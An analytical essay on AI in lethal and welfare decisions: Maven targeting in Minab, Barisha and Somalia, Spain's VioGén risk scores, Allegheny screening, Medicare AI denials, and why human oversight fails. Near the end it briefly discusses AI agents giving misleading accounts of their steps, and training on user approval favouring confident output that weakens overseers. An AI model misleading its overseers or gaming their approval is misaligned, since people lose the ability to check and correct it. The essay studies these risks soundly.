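The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once belonged to the base. Missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February 2026. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, and attributed them to a US strike with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The best-supported figure is 157, though it may be incomplete.

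By June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by late October. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may want to shift the blame. Reporters have only partly been able to check their accounts.

The accounts agree on how the error began. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base years earlier, and that satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. The official target database still listed the site as military. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created coordinates from this old label without comparing it with current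 images.

Several people and programs could have caught the mistake. The Decoder's account of this comes from the Los Angeles Times, EconoTimes' account comes from Bloomberg, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) draws on CNN.

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019 | The analyst's software had no link to the target database, and the note never reached commanders | The Decoder |
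| Staff reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated the database | The Decoder |
| Alerts in the targeting software warned that intelligence was old | Senior officials ignored them for "expediency" | The New Arab |
| An optional vetting step tests the intelligence behind a target | It is unclear whether anyone requested it | The Decoder |
| Specialists in civilian harm could have assessed the site | They did not, after staff cuts and changes to their role | EconoTimes |
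| Software could have compared old and new satellite images | It is unclear whether anyone requested it | Albergotti |

The missed note was a record-keeping failure that could have happened without any AI. The target database dates from the 1980s and still needs a lot of manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

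The ignored alerts are more troubling because the software's warning was correct. Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. If both reports are true, people relied too much on the machine's proposed targets and too little on its warnings. Both behaviors may have the same explanation, since accepting a proposal and dismissing a warning both save time.

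### What AI contributed at Minab

Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the base would have been on the long-standing target list, and that Maven's AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. The Pentagon would not tell Futurism whether AI had played any part. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven's recommendations for the first day had included the school's site.

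These accounts can be reconciled if people put the site on the list years ago and Maven later picked it out for an early strike. In October David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision, which fits either account. The language model's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested the thousand targets, while Albergotti describes it as summarising documents.

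If AI had no part in choosing the school, the case is poor evidence that software picks bad targets, but it still shows that a person's approval is a weak safeguard. Analysts, reviewers and a commander were all involved in the decision, and the strike went ahead because they were judging an outdated description. A better targeting program using the same database would have given them the same description.

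If Maven did recommend the site, it may have contributed by moving an old mistake to the top of the list. Whether that caused deaths depends on what planners would have done without Maven. They might have attacked fewer places on the first day, left this one for later and had time to look at it. Or they might have hit it anyway, since the IRGC's navy was a leading target of the campaign (The New York Times, 2026). The published accounts do not show which would have happened.

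Other decisions also weakened the checks. The Pentagon was preparing a plan to reduce civilian deaths, but Trump administration officials stalled it in 2025, according to ProPublica.

### A correct detection in Barisha

The database entry for the building in Minab was wrong, but in Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, the software seems to have been right. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, with most of their surveillance on it. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that The Intercept published with Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost an arm.

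The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

If that account is accurate, Barisha is better evidence than Minab that a targeting program can lead to deaths. Without the program, the labourers would probably have driven past unnoticed. Its narrow task was to find vehicles, and it did so correctly, so a test of how accurately Maven finds vehicles would count Barisha as a success. But somebody then had to judge quickly, during a raid, whether this vehicle was a threat. A correct output can therefore lead people to make a wrong decision they would otherwise have avoided.

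### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's software reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, where US forces were fighting the militant group al-Shabaab. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
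|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes this could be chance.

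More importantly, the rules for strikes had loosened in early 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Until then, US forces could generally attack suspected al-Shabaab members only if they threatened the United States, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Afterwards they could attack anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies. This alone could explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths. The change came some months before Maven arrived, so the looser rules covered only part of the "before" period but all of the "after" period.

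Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The study's main claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair, but these figures could not have shown a reduction even if there had been one. If Maven had prevented some deaths while the new rules caused many more, the table could look the same.

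### Could targeting software save civilians?

There is a good argument that software could help reviewers find civilian sites on a target list. The school in Minab was visible online, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send the anomalies to a person. Suppose such a program checks the 1,000 imaginary targets and flags eight of the ten civilian sites and, by mistake, 5% of the 990 military ones. Reviewers would then have about 58 cases to examine. At two hours each, twenty people could finish in under six hours, instead of four days for the whole list. The program would still miss two civilian sites, and the reviewers would have to recognise the other eight.

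The alerts in Minab show why that last condition matters. Flagging a doubtful target doesn't save anyone if commanders can ignore the flag because they are in a hurry.

Software may also be worse than people at some of the work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Newer versions may well do better, but noticing that a base has become a school is a different task.

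The larger difficulty is that commanders can use the time they save to attack more targets rather than to check them. If a program halves the number of civilians who die per strike, but commanders launch three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Albergotti thinks automation may prove safer overall but concedes that it could also make deadly errors at scale. A faster campaign might save lives by ending the war sooner, but greater accuracy per strike would not prove that it does.

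Some of this could be tested without carrying out strikes. A military could run the software on old target lists that contain known schools and hospitals, and count how many of these it flags and how many military sites it flags by mistake. Officers could then review similar lists with and without the software, to show whether they act on its warnings and whether they wrongly approve more sites when it recommends them. The experiments with radiologists use planted errors in a similar way.

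To get evidence from real campaigns, researchers would need a record of every strike showing whether software proposed the target, what independent evidence people examined, and who died. They could then compare similar strikes under the same rules, which the Somalia figures do not allow. They would also have to count all strikes, because the software might have increased the total.

The Pentagon can supply part of such a record when it has to. In a report that Congress requires, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In Somalia, US Africa Command announced at least 104 strikes between January and the end of November 2026, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at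 Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

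## Risk scores: police protection and approval of medical care

An official who wrongly refuses someone police protection or medical treatment can often reverse the decision the next day, and the person can usually appeal. But this prevents harm only if somebody reviews the case in time, and a low risk score can result in nobody reviewing it.

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer answered 35 questions in a program called VioGén, which rated her risk of another attack as low, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star, describes her case and several others. The decision was safety-critical even though the attack came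 weeks later, because nothing corrected the rating in time.

### How VioGén works

In July 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén, a statistical model that estimates how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. The questions include whether he used a weapon, whether the violence has escalated, and whether she has told him she wants to leave, and some answers count for more than others.

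The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. An officer, never the victim, fills in the form and should try to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses. The program then assigns one of four levels. Officers may raise the level if they know of a danger that the form leaves out, but they may not lower it. The table combines the main measures with the number of active cases at the end of October 2026, reported in Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026).

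| Level | Active cases | Main police measures | Routine reassessment |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Safety advice and follow-up calls | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional checks at her home and workplace | Within 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, and a request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | Permanent protection in person | Within 72 hours |

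Officers can only raise the risk level, so they can correct one that is too low but not one that is too high. This is safer for the woman they are assessing, but it may leave other women with less protection. One police union says that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

Officers accept the program's rating about 95% of the time, according to a 2014 study cited in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, though the figure may be out of date. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) attributes officers' trust in the scores to automation bias, because they often accepted the ratings despite warning signs. The 95% figure alone does not establish automation bias, because officers who fill in the form have already given the program much of what they know and would often agree with its rating even after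 careful thought. A better measure would be how often they raise the risk level when they know of a danger that the form omits.

### Women killed after a low rating

From 2007 to 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain, and VioGén had assessed 247 of them. The ministry would not release those women's ratings, but the New York Times found ratings for 98 women who were killed in reports by a judicial agency. VioGén had rated 55 of them "negligible" or "low", the bottom two of the five levels it then used.

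The ratings may still have been useful. About 83% of active cases were rated below medium, so about 81 of the 98 deaths would have been among them if the ratings were unrelated to homicide. On these figures, women rated medium or higher were nearly four times as likely to be killed as those rated lower, even though the police protected them more closely. The comparison is rough because the reports on the deaths date from 2010 to 2022 and the case counts from 2024.

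More than half the deaths can still come from the low-rated group because it is so large. Treating every low-rated woman as high-risk would multiply the number of high-risk cases by almost 90, far more than the police could handle. The ministry says homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03% of the women in the system have been killed. It also points out that some were killed more than a year after their first assessment, or by a different partner.

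Some of the wrong ratings probably stemmed from missing information. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbours said that nobody had interviewed them. Another woman, Luz, was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and they repeatedly rated her as low-risk. After a specialist lawyer helped her, they raised her rating to extreme and guarded her around the clock.

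A judge can provide a second check on a risk rating, but not an independent one if the judge relies on that rating. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and a judge refused a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a judge who let a father keep seeing his two daughters, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. The father killed them seven months later.

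Many of the women who die never come to the attention of the police. Of the 47 women killed by partners or former partners in 2026 up to 23 November, 13 had previously reported abuse. A better questionnaire could not have helped most of the other 34.

### Predicting homicide

VioGén's developers have also tried to predict homicide separately from other violence. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) compared 159 killings with a random sample of reported cases that did not end in death. The odds of homicide were about eight times as high if the man had threatened suicide, and six times as high if he had money or work problems. Physical violence was less common in the homicide cases, so a form designed to predict another beating can underestimate the risk of murder. The comparison is uneven, though, because fewer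 than three in ten of the killed women had ever reported the man.

The resulting scale flagged 84% of the homicide cases and wrongly flagged 40% of the others. Of the women it flagged, 19% had been killed, but this share was so high only because homicides made up about a tenth of the test data. If 0.03% of reported women are killed and the error rates stay the same, about one in 1,600 flagged women would be killed. The error rates may also be worse in practice, because for the killed women who had never gone to the police, specialists completed the form after the death, using findings from fatality reviews that an officer would not have at a first interview.

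A flag like this is too unreliable to justify round-the-clock protection, but it can justify cheaper measures. The system now marks cases as being of "special relevance" when they show signs of potentially lethal violence, and it notifies the courts. If such a case is at the medium risk level, the police must ask prosecutors to seek an electronic tag for the man. In August 2026 there were 14,046 such cases, 12,915 of them at the medium level (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*).

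The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024. The 2025 rules removed the "negligible" level and require a first reassessment within 15 days for a low-rated woman who obtains a restraining order. Hemid had obtained one a few days after the attack, so today the police would have to reassess her case well before the seventh week, though that would not guarantee a better rating. Lina, a woman in Benalmádena, died in February 2025, three weeks after VioGén rated her as medium-risk and before her 30-day review was due. Her former partner is accused of killing her.

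### Judging a score that changes the outcome

The government says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, and the ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence. But without a comparison group, the figures don't show that VioGén caused the fall. If more women with milder cases came forward over the years, the share of women attacked again would have fallen even if protection had made no difference.

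Comparing the ratings with later attacks is also misleading, because a high rating brings protection that may prevent the predicted attack. If VioGén rates 100 women as high-risk and 900 as low-risk, and only the first group receives protection, that group may suffer fewer attacks than it would have without protection.

| Women attacked again | Rated high (100) | Rated low (900) |
|---|---:|---:|
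| If nobody receives protection | 40 (40%) | 45 (5%) |
| If protection prevents half the attacks | 20 (20%) | 45 (5%) |
| If protection prevents nine in ten attacks | 4 (4%) | 45 (5%) |

The ratings in the last row are right about which women are at higher risk. They appear worthless because the women rated high are attacked less often than the others, but 36 of the 96 apparent false alarms were attacks that the police prevented. More effective protection makes the ratings look worse, as López-Ossorio and colleagues point out about their own system.

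Protection may have prevented some attacks, but the ministry cannot show that an apparent false alarm was a prevented attack just by pointing out that no attack took place. If only 4 of the 100 women had been in danger and the protection had done nothing, the police records would be the same.

A death after a low rating is similarly hard to interpret, because a higher rating might not have prevented it. Hemid's husband largely ignored the restraining order against him, according to her family and friends, and eight of the women killed in 2026 had such orders in force. Nobody knows what proportion of killings high-risk protection prevents, but if it were half, rating the 55 women correctly would have saved about 27 of them.

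Repeat attacks are also hard to count, because they usually enter the records only if the woman reports them, and women in frequent contact with the police may report more of them. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues asked whether women born abroad suffer fewer repeat attacks or just return to the police less often. They found that these women were heavily over-represented among those killed after reporting abuse, which suggests that the records miss some of the danger they face.

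Researchers could measure the effect of protection by comparing women who score just above and just below the threshold for a level, as a team at Stanford did with a hospital alarm. The comparison would have to use the program's original rating, because officers may have raised the level for the women who worried them most. It would also provide little evidence about women far from the threshold.

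Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that police protection based on risk scores reduces repeat violence. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* found that charging the offender substantially reduced repeat violence, but found no comparable benefit from protective services that police assigned through a risk assessment. The study did not test VioGén, whose protection may work better.

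The ministry has rarely given researchers the data they would need. In 2018 it did not accept an offer from Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, to audit the system confidentially and for free. Eticas then audited the system from outside. López-Ossorio, who works for the ministry, dismisses that audit because it did not use VioGén's data. He also worries that an external audit could endanger the women in the system. These concerns are serious and justify controlling access to the data, but they do not justify going without an independent evaluation.

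### Overriding wrong scores in Allegheny County

An accident in Pennsylvania provided better evidence on whether staff notice wrong scores. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect. It uses public records to give each case a score from 1 to 20, and the worker decides whether to send someone to investigate. If the risk is above a certain level, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

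For some time, a software fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have noticed the danger from the call or from the county's records, which they could still open. Most had also learned the job before the tool existed.

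Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. This difference does not establish human correction, which requires most overrides to be right. Unless about 40% or more of the flags were mistaken, most overrides went against flags the tool should have shown. Some of those overrides may still have been good decisions, because a family can have a high score and not need another investigation.

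De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the workers' decisions with the corrected score, but not with what would have happened to each child. The visits provide some independent support for those decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families that call workers screened out, so the study cannot show how many children in danger they missed.

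Allegheny's workers departed from the score far more often than Spanish police officers do. This does not show that the Allegheny workers have better judgment, because the Spanish officers supply the program's information themselves and can change its rating in only one direction.

### Approving treatment under Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington on 1 January 2026. Doctors there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, including knee operations and steroid injections for back pain, must now ask a technology company first. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, explains that AI assesses the request and a clinician at the company must review any denial.

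EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for the records of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge. The records show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them denied more requests than it approved. They do not show how many denials were mistaken. Some denials may have spared patients harm, because unnecessary procedures carry risks and CMS says it chose treatments that are prone to overuse or fraud.

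There is also good evidence of delays. CMS promises an answer within 72 hours, but one answer took 83 days. Senator Cantwell's office, which opposes the pilot, published hospital data showing that patients in Washington waited two to four times longer for the affected procedures. The evidence of harm comes mostly from doctors and patients, and none of the accounts cited here describes a death. Medical staff in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited, and Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, was denied a back injection three times.

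Critics allege that the companies deny care for profit. The companies earn money from the spending they prevent, though not from denials reversed on appeal, and a poor quality score reduces their pay by only 5% to 10%. This gives them a motive but does not prove that they acted on it. CMS replies that quality scores and human review protect patients. According to a June letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026), CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot, which makes its claim hard to check.

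Most of these treatments relieve pain, so a wrong denial will usually prolong suffering rather than kill. The same review process would be far more dangerous for urgent care, because a three-week appeal may be tolerable for a knee operation but is too slow for someone who needs an air ambulance. A planning document from June 2025 lists air ambulances and cancer treatment as possible additions in later years.

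### Predicting how long patients need care

UnitedHealth, an American insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care in places such as nursing homes after they leave hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the program to override doctors and wrongly end coverage. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news outlet STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, staff meeting that goal could adjust the length by only about five hours to account for anything the program did not know about the patient.

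UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Optum told Becker's that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims in the families' lawsuit but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its insurance contracts and failed to act in good faith, as Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, and the case was still undecided in August. Even if the families win on these claims, the verdict would not establish that the program caused a death. That would require proof that a patient lost care because of the program's prediction and would have lived longer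 with that care.

If staff did keep stays close to the prediction, the program's accuracy would also be hard to judge. An insurer that stops paying on the predicted day may cause the patient to leave that day, and the prediction would then look nearly perfect in the records, whether or not the patient was well enough to go home. VioGén has the opposite problem, because it can look less accurate than it is when the police prevent the attacks it predicts.

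## Why a human check can fail

Human oversight relies on a person to notice and stop a machine's errors. Nearly every system described so far had such a person, whether a nurse, a driver, an officer or a clinician at an insurance contractor.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they conclude that an overseer needs the power to change the system's behavior or its effects, enough knowledge to see the risk and a way to avert it, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly.

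On this account, skill and time affect whether an overseer can meet the conditions, but are not separate conditions themselves. An untrained person, for example, may look at the right instrument and learn nothing from it. Listing skill and time separately still helps, because an organisation has to provide them in different ways.

| What the overseer needs | A case where it was missing or in doubt |
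|---|---|
| Information about the case | Police rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, and her neighbours said nobody had interviewed them |
| Skill to judge it | The pilots of Air France 447 had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings |
| Time | The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet had about a minute to decide |
| Power to stop the action | An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site in Minab had changed, but the note never reached commanders |
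| Self-control | The BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia was drunk |
| A motive to step in | The clinicians who review Medicare denials in the WISeR pilot work for companies that earn money from the spending they prevent |

Self-control can fail even in a conscientious person. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight is ineffective by Sterz and colleagues' definition.

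An overseer may also have power in name only. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. They distinguish these cases from options that are real but unattractive. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted a sepsis alert, may have had the power to refuse the blood test, as her hospital says, but she thought she could be disciplined for refusing.

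An overseer catches a machine's error only if five conditions are met: they have evidence of it, recognise it, have time to act, are able to act and are willing to. Strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the overseer will catch 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of errors. Training that made recognition certain would raise this to only 41%. If the evidence never reaches the overseer, training makes no difference.

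According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The paper also accounts for the risks that people introduce by intervening. An overseer who catches a third of the errors but also stops many correct actions may do more harm than good.

### Rules that assume the check works

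In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others let people depart from the machine's output, or require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An official who signs whatever the machine produces may satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. People who do have discretion often use it badly. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate, and American judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Explanations of the machine's output, which are meant to make human review meaningful, can lead people to trust wrong outputs more.

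Requiring a human check can do harm if the check does not work. Suppose officials decide 5% of cases wrongly, and a cheaper program decides 10% wrongly. A regulator who expects human reviewers to catch eight in ten of the program's errors will approve it, because only 2% of cases would then be decided wrongly. If the reviewers catch only two in ten, the error rate is 8%, and the public is worse off than before. The regulator would have rejected the program without the promise of a human check.

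Green's best example of this reasoning is a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's worries about their accuracy and fairness still apply.

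Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, as Green acknowledges. In three of the seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, most of the clinicians' overrides were right. Green also cites Bainbridge's point that it is ironic to ask people to check a machine that outperforms them, but a less accurate person may still have information the machine lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has broken his leg.

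The argument about harmful rules holds despite these exceptions, because oversight still often fails and lawmakers rarely ask for evidence that it works. A regulator could ask whether a system would be acceptable if its overseers caught no errors. If so, the human check matters little, but otherwise someone should measure how many errors the overseers catch before the regulator approves the system. Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the oversight in public before using either, but does not want to remove people from these decisions.

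### Losing the skill to check

Even an overseer who starts out with the necessary skill may lose it after a machine has long helped with the task, which is called deskilling. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

A study of four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using it to point out possible growths. In the three months before, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

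This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop, such as a difference in patients between the two periods. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients without having lost any skill.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like, so if the AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely to have changed how they searched. In an experiment cited in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when a detection program was running. Doctors who are used to a program showing them where to look may search less widely when it is off.

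Pedersen and colleagues ran their own trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
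| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but this does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were plausibly between 24% lower and 12% higher afterward. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were plausibly between 11% and 47% lower. The two studies measured slightly different things, but a drop of 11% to 24% would fit both.

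The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on it, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in between could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

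Other studies give some reason for optimism. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady during three years of AI use, though learning over time complicates that result too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

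Even if deskilling caused the entire Polish drop, AI could still help doctors find more growths overall. In the trial of 685 people described earlier, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 percentage points. With a gain that large, a clinic that lost six points in its unaided examinations would still find adenomas in more patients if it used AI in more than about 29% of all its examinations. If AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in Norway, any loss of skill lowers the overall detection rate.

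None of these studies measured how well doctors using the program spot growths that it misses, which is the skill that matters most for oversight. A doctor who performs as well as ever without the program might still miss such growths when using it.

### AI agents and their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. But people who hand a task over to an agent get less practice at it, and constant requests for approval wear down their attention. The agent also produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan.

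Training could also make human checks less reliable. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such output, which gives the next overseer less reason to look closely.

This position paper draws on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. Several of these studies are about people who use AI to do their work, such as writing an essay, not people who oversee the AI. A student who has a program write an essay gets no practice at writing one, while a radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the program's answer practises on every scan.

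Parts of the argument apply only weakly to narrow tasks. An agent may make a mistake in any of dozens of steps, and its account of those steps may be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues themselves contrast this with older systems, which gave the overseer a single output to judge, such as a risk score. A radiologist checks one answer against one scan, and a tissue sample may later show whether the radiologist or the machine was right.

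Fatigue is as much of a problem in narrow tasks as in broad ones, because it comes from repetition. The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had one simple question to answer each time, and so do nurses who dismiss sepsis alerts without reading them. Loss of practice is a danger mainly when the machine carries out the task itself, as an autopilot does. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether it is also a danger when the machine only advises.

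The training problem arises only if developers measure success by people's approval. Developers of a sepsis model avoid it if they train the model on independent evidence of which patients had sepsis. Using the diagnoses that staff recorded gives less protection, because the model's own alerts may have influenced those diagnoses.

A narrow task can also be one step in a longer process, as in military targeting. The officer who approves a strike is in much the same position as someone approving an AI agent's plan.

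Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The speed of improvement matters less for a hospital that uses the same program for years. But people can adapt only if they find out when the machine is wrong, and in the experiment with heart sounds, most participants never reported that the machine had got worse.

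### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, the overseer is usually the easiest person to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The crash of Air France 447 is one of Elish's examples.

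Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The blame had some basis, because the detective should have looked for other evidence. But the companies had chosen to sell the system for police work, and the chief's department had chosen to use it.

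Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to decide when such blame is fair. They argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. An overseer who lacked the information to spot an error was therefore not responsible for catching it, and the blame belongs with whoever could have supplied that information. People who bring the problem on themselves are an exception. The driver in Philadelphia could not watch the road properly while drunk, but she was responsible for driving in that state.

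Courts do not always put all the blame on the operator. A jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a crash in which the driver had bent down to look for his phone.

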